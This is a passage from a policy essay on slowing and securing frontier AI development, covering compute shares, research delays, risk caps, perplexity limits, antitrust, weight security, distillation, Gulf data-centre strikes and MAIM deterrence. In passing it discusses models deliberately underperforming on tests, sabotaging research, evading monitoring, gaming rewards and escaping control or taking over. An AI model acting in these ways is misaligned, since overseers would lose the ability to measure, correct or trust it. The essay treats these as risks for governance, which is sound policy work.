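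The safety share raises a harder problem, because much research improves both safety and capability. The forecasters would avoid judging each project by requiring companies to publish the results and, with limited exceptions, the code. A company that used this compute to make its models more capable would then be paying for research that every competitor could use. But researchers might keep their best experiments out of the published share, because publishing them would reveal how the company's real models work. The share would start at 5% and rise to 25% once it produced useful safety work.

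If capabilities kept rising at the old rate, officials would know that the shares were too generous or that companies were evading them. To measure how fast capabilities were rising, officials would need to test companies' internal models. A company could train a model to do badly on those tests, so testers would again have to check for hidden ability.

A fixed percentage also constrains companies less as they grow. Cutting Anthropic's research share from about two thirds to 5% would be a 13-fold reduction, but if its compute spending kept growing fourfold a year, as it has recently, the 5% would equal the original amount in less than two years. In the AI Futures Project's own modelling, constant shares also gain most of their extra time while models are still relatively weak, when the time is less valuable. Officials would probably have to lower the shares as capabilities rose.

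### Keeping the newest models out of AI research

A government could let companies train new models without limiting their compute, and instead forbid them to use any model for AI research until nine months after its training ended. If scores on Epoch AI's index kept rising at their recent pace, researchers would be using models about ten points behind the best. The AI Futures Project recommends either this rule or the compute shares.

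The more each model sped up work on the next, the larger the delay's effect would be. People who doubt that automated research will take off could therefore accept the rule and expect to lose little. The delay would also give testers months to find out whether a new model was trustworthy before it could sabotage research or pass its own aims to its successor. The public might get a model before its developer could use it for research.

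Auditors would have to read records of what each model did and decide whether it was helping with AI research. A company could evade the rule by describing AI research as product development, asking a new model for general advice that its researchers then applied, or abusing an exemption for safety research. The forecasters would drop exemptions that made the rule too easy to evade. Heavy use of the newest model for supposed safety research, followed by unexplained gains in the next model, would be a warning sign.

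Amodei has adopted a much milder version. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable, and he wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. On Epoch AI's trend, 14 days corresponds to about half a point of progress and 90 days to about three and a half. Anthropic's rule exempts safety and security work, and the company decides what qualifies. A delay of this length gives testers some useful time but would not slow development much.

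### Capping the assessed risk

The last instrument limits danger directly. Several independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work would cause an irreversible catastrophe during a coming period, and the government would cap the weighted average of their estimates. To stay below the cap, a company would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is low enough. It could reduce the risk by slowing down, improving its monitoring, withdrawing a misbehaving model or choosing a safer but less efficient design.

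A limit that looks small for one month can add up to a very large risk. Suppose there are three companies, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe every month. The chance of getting through *n* months safely is

0.99^(3*n*)

If three companies each run an independent 1% risk of causing a catastrophe every month, the chance of avoiding one is 97% after one month and 0.99^51, or about 60%, after 17 months. The cumulative risk is then about 40%, a level that five companies would reach in about ten months. A government that wants to limit the total risk therefore has to divide the risk it will allow among the companies, and lower each one's share when another joins.

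As an example, the AI Futures Project supposes that AI would need 18 months at full speed to go from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance that AI would irreversibly take over. Good regulation might cut that chance to 40% without letting China get ahead. But if regulation extended the 18 months to 30, a monthly risk of 1% per company would add up to 60%. Keeping the total at 40% would require a monthly cap of about 0.57% per company. Even the 1% cap allows about 14,000 times as much risk per hour as American aviation rules, which limit catastrophic failures to one per billion flight hours.

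Nobody can yet measure such risks to within a fraction of a percentage point. METR has published a risk report based on access to several companies, but it contains no numerical estimates. Averages can also hide serious disagreement. If three equally weighted assessors put the monthly risk at 0.1%, 0.4% and 2.4%, the company passes with an average of 0.97%, even though one assessor believes the risk is more than twice the limit.

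Companies would press assessors for lower risk estimates, and might neglect long-term safety research that wouldn't improve their next assessment. Estimates that always fell just below the cap would be suspicious, as would a serious incident at a company rated very low-risk. The forecasters consider a well-run risk cap the best of their four instruments, but also the one that corrupt or incompetent officials could most easily ruin. Until assessors have a record of accurate forecasts, their estimates would work better as a prompt for closer inspection than as a precise legal limit.

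### An if-then rule

The Institute for Progress would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are dangerous enough to restrict. The threshold might be that AI designs most of a company's experiments and people review few of them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff from that activity to serving customers, developing new applications, or research that makes models safer and society better able to cope with them.

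This version could still allow much faster progress than today's. It may also be easier to agree on, since people who expect automation to stall would think the restrictions will never apply. The institute worries that without such a plan, a frightened public would demand cruder measures, such as a ban on new data centres.

However, the institute has not set the thresholds, and no current law makes companies report how much of their research AI does. In the institute's most worrying scenario, jumps in capability as large as the one Mythos brought could come every week or even every day. Officials could not hold a new debate after each jump, so Congress would have to decide the consequences of crossing a threshold when it sets the threshold. The AI Futures Project suggests starting aggressive pacing when companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its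 members' median estimates for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030.

### A limit measured by perplexity

On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing. Altman and Brockman favour using perplexity alongside other tests to measure capability.

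Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Software divides the text into short pieces called tokens, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = average of −ln(*p*)

Engineers also call this number the loss. Suppose a model gave the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 in two predictions. The average of −ln(*p*) is 1.39, and the perplexity is *e*^1.39, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower loss or perplexity means better predictions.

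*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well OpenAI's models have predicted the company's main test text over time. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 (lower is better). OpenAI saw major new abilities in hacking and mathematics appear below 0.8. Pachocki expects more between 0.7 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. A limit on this score could therefore cover abilities that nobody has thought to test. Pachocki wants developers to stop at a common limit until they reach a specific goal in monitoring, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

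Kaplan replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. It measures only pretraining, so it misses everything that reinforcement learning adds. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the comparison he drew from OpenAI's figures, using Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index:

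| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warns that a cap on pretraining could push companies towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to seek high scores by improper means. Evidence from Anthropic's recent models partly supports his warning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that automated tests found slightly less misaligned behaviour in the larger models, though those models' greater awareness of being tested makes the results harder to trust.

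The size of this gap is uncertain. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had equal perplexity. Their capability scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for closed models, a perplexity cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Progress might slow less than that, because companies under a cap would put all their effort into the methods it did not cover.

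Companies' models are also hard to compare because each company divides text into tokens differently and tests on its own data. A government tester could reduce this problem by scoring every base model on the same secret text and measuring the loss per character. A larger test set would also help. OpenAI admits to using only a small amount of test text, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve may partly be an artefact of measurement (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

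Training compute would be an even worse measure. According to Faisal, Anthropic disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP. That much compute costs about $140 million on H100 chips, at $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation. A compute cap set for a $20 billion run would not have covered these models, and even California's threshold would have missed most of that year's Claude releases.

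Kaplan would combine a capability index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the figures. These three measures would cover more of the danger than perplexity alone, though a model could deliberately score badly on the first two. Perplexity is still useful as an additional limit, because unexpectedly good prediction can give early warning of capabilities that reinforcement learning has not yet brought out.

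### What competition law allows

Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, warned that coordinating a slowdown would raise antitrust issues. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and American courts usually treat a deal between competitors to limit output as illegal in itself. An agreement by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to delay their next models could look like such a deal.

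Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work, but the Supreme Court ruled against them. EU competition law expressly covers agreements to limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum.

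Companies have more freedom to campaign together for a law, develop common tests, or write voluntary safety standards through an open process. Each may also decide on its own to stop at a published limit. The antitrust risk grows when they negotiate the limit, promise one another to obey it, or exchange confidential plans, because a court can infer an agreement from meetings followed by matching conduct. The September accord with President Trump commits its signatories to develop standards and best practices, but it does not by itself suspend competition law. The Justice Department can tell companies whether it intends to challenge a plan, though its answer would not stop a customer from suing.

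An exemption would therefore need to be based on a statute. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence in antitrust cases if they join a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors for national defence. The attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose, officials must attend the meetings, and the agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to organise pandemic supplies. Governments have used the act mainly to increase production, so companies that relied on it to limit production could expect a challenge in court.

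A new exemption for AI could borrow most of these conditions. It should specify the measure and the limit, ban any discussion of prices or customers, and let new companies join on equal terms. Auditors could collect confidential figures so that competitors don't see each other's plans. But the exemption would not bind European authorities, which would ask whether the restriction was indispensable and whether consumers received a fair share of the benefit. Congress could avoid most of the problem by imposing the limit itself, because companies that obey a law are not making an agreement with each other.

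### The case against pacing

Slower development would delay the benefits of more capable models. The Institute for Progress mentions faster economic growth and cures for diseases, and a patient who dies during a two-year delay cannot benefit from a drug discovered afterwards. Compute shares would partly offset this loss, since a 70% minimum would roughly double the part of Anthropic's computing that serves customers, who could do more with existing models while they waited for better ones. A full stop on training is much harder to justify unless the danger is close.

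Foreign competition limits how long one country can hold back. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American progress halved and Chinese progress did not slow, a seven-month lead would last 14 months. If the lead is only 93 days, as the comparison of open-weight models suggests, it would last about six months. Chinese developers would probably slow down somewhat too, because they would have fewer new models to distil and fewer ideas to copy. The AI Futures Project estimates that they would need about a year to catch up even if American companies stopped completely. A domestic slowdown could therefore last months, perhaps a year, but a much longer one would need an agreement with China.

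Officials could also abuse these powers. The Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic in June shows how easily a safety decision can look like a political one. Compute shares are harder to abuse than risk estimates because every company faces the same percentages and an auditor can prove that a company broke the rule. A biased risk assessor can claim to have made an honest judgement. This is a strong reason to begin with simple rules, even though a good risk cap would be more precise.

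Some critics doubt the companies' motives. Anthropic announced its six-week delay 11 days after its shares began trading. The price rose about 7% that morning, though Tech Trenches concedes that index funds were buying the stock that day. As with approval rules, leading companies may hope to hold back their challengers, but that is a reason to have independent auditors check every company, including those that asked for the rules.

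A trial would have much smaller downsides than a full slowdown. The AI Futures Project's members disagree about whether aggressive pacing would already be worthwhile, but they all support a moderate trial now, preferably a requirement that companies use 5% to 20% of their compute for published safety research. Even at 20%, most of a company's compute would remain free for customers and new models. Officials would also learn whether auditors could tell what the rest of the chips were doing.

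## Protecting models and data centres from theft and attack

A government that slows its own companies gains little if a rival can steal their newest model or copy much of it through ordinary customer accounts. Since March 2026, when Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf, governments have also had to plan for physical attacks. Keeping the model secret and keeping the site running are largely separate jobs, because thieves want a copy of the weights and attackers want to damage a large building.

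### What a thief or attacker would want

A model's weights are the most valuable single target because they hold the result of all the computing, data and research behind it. They are also easier to guard than ideas. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report based on input from 21 security experts, points out that nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers or pass them on in conversation.

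Training methods are harder to contain because a few lines of code or a short conversation can give some of them away, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The paper's main remedy is to let researchers see only what their jobs require, which slows research that depends on people sharing ideas. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, uploaded more than a thousand confidential documents about the company's AI supercomputers to a personal account while building AI companies in China, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Front Line of the AI Race*. A federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

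Spies can tamper with chips before delivery or try to read data from them while the chips are running. An attacker who only wants to stop a training run can damage the data centre's building, cooling, power supply or network links.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery, stolen passwords and armed break-ins. Some are cheap. A $180 USB cable, for example, can give an attacker full remote control of a device. RAND then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) based on which attackers a system can probably withstand. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for the top level, which the last row of the table draws on.

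| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Commercial security products, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, and only through software that makes copying hard |
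| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No outside network connection; shielded equipment; intensive staff vetting |

Thiergart and colleagues describe the SL5 attacker as equivalent to about 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. A state that spent $1 billion to steal a model that cost $20 billion to train would spend a twentieth of what the developer did.

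Limiting how fast data can leave a data centre works well against theft because model weights are so large. Copying the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 would take about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but 144 days at one megabit per second. The slower connection can still carry roughly 30,000 tokens of text per second, which is plenty for a research team but far too little for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

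The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3. The report cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. If the rating is right, a capable state could probably steal either company's weights, and a company below SL3 might not reliably stop a criminal group or a dishonest employee.

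The companies' statements make the rating plausible. Anthropic responded that defending against advanced state-backed threats would take more investment and cooperation with government, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). OpenAI said it used multiple layers of protection, including AI tools. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built restricted clusters for its most sensitive models. Its six-week delay in pretraining was partly to give it time to protect its weights. Tech Trenches notes that the company had already told investors about a delay for that purpose in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

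As of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of weight theft, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, although RAND counts one or arguably two earlier leaks of leading models. This is only mildly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Why SL5 probably needs government help

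A company can interview job applicants and their references, but it cannot search intelligence files for links to a foreign spy agency. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5. Governments also know more than companies about how foreign agencies break into systems. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that companies will need advice and support from intelligence and security agencies at the upper end of SL4 and at SL5.

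Chip makers generally do not design the security features of commercial chips to withstand physical attacks, and new hardware protections take years to develop. Governments could speed up development by demanding such protections in the chips they buy.

The task force behind the SL5 draft wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach that level within six months of deciding to do so. The first run the size of the $20 billion example could come before then. Finished models may be easier to protect. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that companies can already use proven technology to build SL5 sites for running trained models. Training is harder to isolate because researchers keep changing the code and bringing in new data.

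The SL5 draft also conflicts with how developers are likely to carry out the largest runs. It confines each protected area that holds weights to one building complex and requires large transfers between these areas to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make training across distant sites infeasible. A 5.8-gigawatt run would probably need several sites, so its developer might have to choose between the largest possible run and the highest level of security.

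The US standards agency, NIST, published draft guidance for AI data centres in August 2026, but *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) describes the guidance's proposals as basic. IAPS recommends introducing a standard in stages, starting with current best practice. A sensible first requirement would be independently tested SL3 protection, with a deadline for reaching SL4. Officials could meanwhile pay for the parts of SL5 that no company can develop alone.

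### Distillation

Guards, shielded rooms and limits on outgoing data do little against distillation, because the copier is a customer collecting answers that the developer means to send out. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough for many of the accounts to pass as busy customers.

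Three US security agencies made broader accusations in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) also names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government probably knows about it. They say companies share bulk-bought subscriptions among developers, switch providers when one blocks them, and use resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around geographic restrictions. China rejects the accusations and has promised countermeasures if the United States uses the accusations to contain Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

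The agencies advise American companies to watch for new accounts that immediately run at full capacity, to share information about suspects, and to subtly alter the answers suspects receive. Altered answers could also mislead honest customers who fall under suspicion. None of these measures would stop a foreign developer from buying records of legitimate users' conversations with the model.

Distilling a model yields less than stealing it, because the distiller has to train its own model on the original's answers, and that model may not reproduce everything the original can do. ChinaTalk estimates that American models and methods together save Chinese developers about seven months, so distillation alone should save them less. But Anthropic warns that the copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The original's developer can reduce the loss by hiding the model's detailed reasoning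 and offering its most dangerous abilities only to vetted customers, though both steps make the product less useful.

### The March 2026 strikes in the Gulf

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at targets across the Middle East. At about 4:30 p.m. local time on 1 March, "objects" struck an Amazon data centre in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire, according to a company notice quoted by 404 Media. The fire service cut off the mains power and the generators. Customers also reported outages in a second group of Amazon's UAE data centres.

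Late on 2 March, US time, Amazon confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its sites in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged a third site, in Bahrain (w.media, *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*). Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* instead attributes the damage in Bahrain to debris from a downed drone.

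Drone strikes on Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain damaged buildings and cut power, and water from the firefighting caused further damage, Fortune (2026) reported. Businesses, banks and government bodies relied on the affected services, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery because of the physical damage, Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported.

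Iran's state-controlled Fars News Agency said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to find out how such centres supported enemy military and intelligence work. The US military ran an unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud, but did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations. In an analysis, the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy, attributed broader aims to Iran: punishing American companies and their customers in the region, and threatening further attacks if it did not get its way.

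About a month later, another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai, and Iran declared 18 large technology companies legitimate military targets, including Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle, Apple and Nvidia. Iran also threatened the $30 billion Stargate data centre in the UAE but did not attack it. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) calls the March strikes the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres in military history.

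### Why the backups failed

Amazon divides each cloud region into "availability zones", groups of data centres whose locations and power supplies are separate enough that one fire or flood should not stop two zones. The drone strikes knocked out two of the UAE region's three zones, according to Rallies' *Drone Strikes Damage AWS UAE, Bahrain Data Centers Causing Service Outages*. Many databases with a copy in each zone accept a change only if most copies confirm it, so they can keep working after losing one of three copies, but not two. The remaining zone may also lack the capacity to take over the work of the other two.

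This design works well against independent accidents. If each zone had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day, two or more would fail on the same day about once in 900 years. But a military raid can hit several zones at once. The raids also reached Bahrain, so customers who had chosen the nearest other region as their backup had problems there too.

A copy on another continent would have survived. Some banks and public bodies are not allowed to store data abroad, so governments need to decide in advance which records can leave the country in an emergency. Estonia already keeps copies of important state databases in Luxembourg.

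### Losing a service and losing a training run

An attack on a data centre that serves customers does harm immediately. Anthropic earned $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day, and a complete outage could cost its customers more than that. However, another site can take over as soon as it has a copy of the weights and enough free chips.

An unfinished model has no customers yet. The developer's loss depends mainly on its checkpoints, saved copies from which training can resume after a fault. A checkpoint contains the weights so far and the other numbers that the training algorithm needs to continue. The $20 billion run uses about $164 million of computing a day. If an attack destroyed its whole cluster on day 90, the loss of computing would depend on the newest copy stored elsewhere:

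| Newest surviving copy | Computing lost |
|---|---|
| None | $14.8 billion |
| 30 days old | $4.9 billion |
| One day old | $164 million |
| One hour old | $7 million |

Even if a copy of the work survives an attack, the developer still needs chips to finish the run. If it had spread the run evenly over five sites and lost one, the other four could finish the remaining 32 days of work in about 40 days. If it had used a single site, it would have to take chips away from customers or wait a year or more for a new data centre. Since leads last only months, the developer could lose its lead even if the attack destroyed almost none of the training.

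Spare copies also give thieves more places to steal from. RAND lists less secure copies among its 38 routes to stealing weights, and advises developers to keep weights on a small number of monitored systems. A reasonable compromise is one or two encrypted copies, at sites as secure as the main one, with the keys stored elsewhere. Couriers could deliver these copies on encrypted drives, as the SL5 draft requires for large transfers. Daily deliveries would limit the loss to little more than a day of training, or about 1% of the run.

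Sabotage of training data can be harder to repair than bomb damage, because recent checkpoints would also be corrupted. Help Net Security cites research which found that the number of poisoned samples needed to corrupt a language model hardly grows with the amount of training data, so a larger run is not much safer. A developer that noticed the corruption after 30 days would need a checkpoint at least that old and would lose $4.9 billion of computing, so it should keep some older checkpoints as well as the latest.

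### Where to build and what to defend

*When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) urges governments to spread data centres across different locations. This is clearly right for customer services. Splitting a training run across sites makes a total loss much less likely, but some interruption more likely. If each of five sites had an independent 2% chance of being hit during the run, the chance of losing at least one would be nearly 10%. Each site also needs its own guards and power supply, and the links between sites need protection.

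American companies are building larger campuses, including an 11-gigawatt site in Texas and a 7.2-gigawatt one in Montana. Older facilities are also concentrated. Balents counts more than 300 data centres in Northern Virginia, close to the Pentagon, and these carry an estimated 70% of the world's internet traffic. Grid operators have warned that the grid was not built to absorb the sudden loss of a very large facility, so a strike on one could also disrupt its neighbours' power supply.

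Data centres within the United States or China are safe from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks, according to the Modern War Institute analysis. Foreign sites offer cheap energy and closer ties with allies, and the US government authorised chip sales to Saudi and Emirati companies partly to keep them using American technology. But the security of foreign sites depends on the host country's politics as well as its defences. China might try to seize data centres in Taiwan, or press Malaysia to deny American companies access to their data centres there.

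Running a model abroad means storing its weights there, and RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes military takeover. The safest arrangement would be to train the most capable models and keep their weights at home, and run only older models at exposed foreign sites. Foreign customers would then have slower connections to the newest models, or no access.

Air defence is a poor way to protect most data centres. Using interceptors there may leave an air base or a city undefended, and an attacker can still hit a substation or gas pipeline outside the site. Fire barriers, well-separated generators and spare transformers are probably better value at most sites. Owners should also agree with the local fire service on when firefighters will cut the backup power. Missile defence makes more sense for a handful of sites that the country could not replace within a year. Balents notes that the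 Pentagon has not yet fully applied the approach of Golden Dome, the US missile-defence programme, to AI data centres.

### Critical-infrastructure status and who pays

Amoah and colleagues also want governments to treat data centres as critical infrastructure. Britain gave them this status in September 2024. In the United States, information technology is already one of 16 critical sectors, but this status mainly brings planning and information sharing. To make a real difference, a law would have to add minimum security standards, warnings from intelligence agencies and priority for repairs. Data centres that hospitals and banks depend on should get priority for electricity, since a training run can usually be delayed.

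Developers and site owners should pay for protection against theft and ordinary intruders, because they profit from the site and choose where to build it. Only a state can provide air defence and foreign intelligence. But if it provided them for free, companies would have less reason to avoid dangerous places. A government could charge more to protect exposed sites or ask the host country to contribute.

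Commercial property insurance usually excludes war damage, so a military strike could leave owners and lenders with the loss. A state guarantee would keep investors willing to build, but it should cover only sites that meet a security standard and keep their backups elsewhere.

### When a data centre becomes a lawful target

Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, attackers may aim only at military objectives. A building counts as one if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. The United States and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but this definition is widely accepted as customary law that binds all states.

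A commercial data centre that runs targeting software for an army could become a lawful target. The attacker would still have to weigh the expected harm to civilians, including people whose banks or hospitals use the same servers, and call off the attack if that harm would be excessive. It is harder to say whether an unfinished model is a lawful target, because it contributes nothing to current fighting but an enemy might point to its intended military use.

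Iran's stated reason for the Bahrain strike is weak on this test, because commanders must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military before they attack it. Its list of 18 companies is also weak as a legal argument, because whether a building is a lawful target depends on what that building does. A military contract at one Microsoft site does not make every Microsoft site a lawful target.

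Balents argues that mixing military and commercial work at one site has become a liability. Governments can reduce the danger by moving military work to dedicated sites away from cities, which would give an enemy a much weaker legal case for bombing the commercial sites. Separate sites would cost more, because idle military chips could not easily serve customers.

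## Preventing war over advanced AI

A war over AI could start in three ways. A state that expects to fall permanently behind might attack its rival while it still can. Automated weapons or command systems might turn a small clash into a large one before leaders could stop it. Or a government might mistake an accident or a test for an attack. Precautions against one danger can worsen another. For example, secrecy may help protect an AI programme from a deliberate strike, but it also makes the programme easier to misread.

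There is no public evidence that any government has gone to war to stop a rival's AI programme. Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf came after a war had begun for other reasons.

### Why a declining state might strike first

The political scientist Robert Powell explained in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) how a shift in power can lead two states to fight even if a peaceful deal would leave both better off. A rising state can promise to treat the other well later, but nothing will force it to keep that promise once it is stronger. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight while its chances are good.

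Suppose two states are dividing a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, and whoever wins a war now gets the prize in both. The declining state would win now with probability *p*, at a cost of *c*, so it can expect 2*p* − *c* from war. If it keeps the peace, the most it can get in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. By the second period its chance of winning a war has changed to *p*′. The rising state could then fight and expect 1 − *p*′ − *c*′, where *c*′ is its own war cost, so it will not accept less than that. This leaves at most *p*′ + *c*′ for the declining state, which therefore prefers war now if

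2*p* − *c* > 1 + *p*′ + *c*′

If *p* is 0.8 and both costs are 0.2, war now is worth 1.4 to the declining state. If its chance of winning later falls to 0.1, the best possible peace is worth 1.3, so it attacks. If its chance falls only to 0.5, peace can be worth up to 1.7, and the two states can reach a deal. The table starts with the case that leads to war and changes one number at a time.

| Change | Value of war now | Value of the best peace | Result |
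|---|---|---|---|
| None (*p*′ = 0.1) | 1.4 | 1.3 | War |
| The rival gains less strength (*p*′ = 0.5) | 1.4 | 1.7 | Peace |
| An attack is less likely to succeed (*p* = 0.7) | 1.2 | 1.3 | Peace |
| An attack costs the attacker more (*c* = 0.4) | 1.2 | 1.3 | Peace |

A joint slowdown could bring about the first of these changes, stronger defences the second, and a believable threat of retaliation the third. But defences take time to build, and a rival that sees them being built has a reason to attack before they are finished, while it is more likely to succeed.

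The formula also assumes that the rising state offers the best terms it could credibly keep. If it instead offered the least the declining state would accept, the declining state would get only what it could expect from fighting later, *p*′ − *c*. At *p*′ = 0.5 that is 0.3, so peace would be worth 1.3 to the declining state, and it would attack in this case too.

In reality, a state can only guess how far it will fall behind. If it thinks *p*′ will be either 0.1 or 0.5, then under the formula's generous assumptions it gains from war only if it is more than 75% sure that *p*′ will be 0.1.

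Most importantly, the calculation leaves out nuclear retaliation. In the case that leads to war, attacking is better than peace by only 0.1. If a nuclear exchange would lower the attacker's payoff by 20, ten times the value of the prize over both periods, a 0.5% chance of one would cancel the gain. The calculation also omits sabotage and other choices short of war, and the possibility that an AI system escapes human control and leaves neither state with the prize.

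Nuclear weapons also limit how much strength a rival could gain from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable a whole nuclear arsenal, because a state can cut its launch systems off from outside networks and dozens of warheads might survive an attack. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that even unjustified fears of a disarming first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

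At the end of 2026, the conditions for a preventive war over AI do not seem to exist, because Chinese developers are only months behind American ones and automated research has not clearly sped up progress. Fully automating research could change that by making a short lead permanent.

### MAIM in its authors' terms

In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argued that advanced AI leads to a form of deterrence they called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds, and a state that expects this has less reason to try. This differs from nuclear deterrence, which works by threatening to destroy an attacker in return.

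*Superintelligence Strategy* presents Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) both as a description of how great powers will behave and as something governments should strengthen. Escalation would start with spying and covert interference with a training run, continue with cyberattacks on data centres, and end with missile strikes on them. Delaney adds other possible forms of escalation: hiring criminals to cut cables, assassinating researchers, and setting off nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would destroy electronics across much of a continent.

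Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, describe what would make such a standoff stable. They argue that states should discuss which projects they would attack and how they would escalate, tie each threat to a concrete security interest, and introduce inspections. States should avoid fortifying their AI projects so heavily that a rival sees the work as a drastic escalation. The original proposal also favoured remote sites, where an attack would kill fewer civilians. Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a way to hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can check one another's conduct more reliably.

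MAIM works by stopping a project rather than punishing an attacker, so it does not depend on weapons that survive a first strike. It can also work without anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage, because repeated training failures delay the developer whoever caused them.

MAIM conflicts with the advice to protect model weights from the most capable states. Delaney notes that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence might oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, because weaker protection lets rivals see more and gives them an alternative to missiles. A state that expects to steal the newest model also has less reason to bomb the data center. But weak security would help criminals and every other state, not just the rival a government wants to reassure. Inspections would be a much safer way to show that rival the project.

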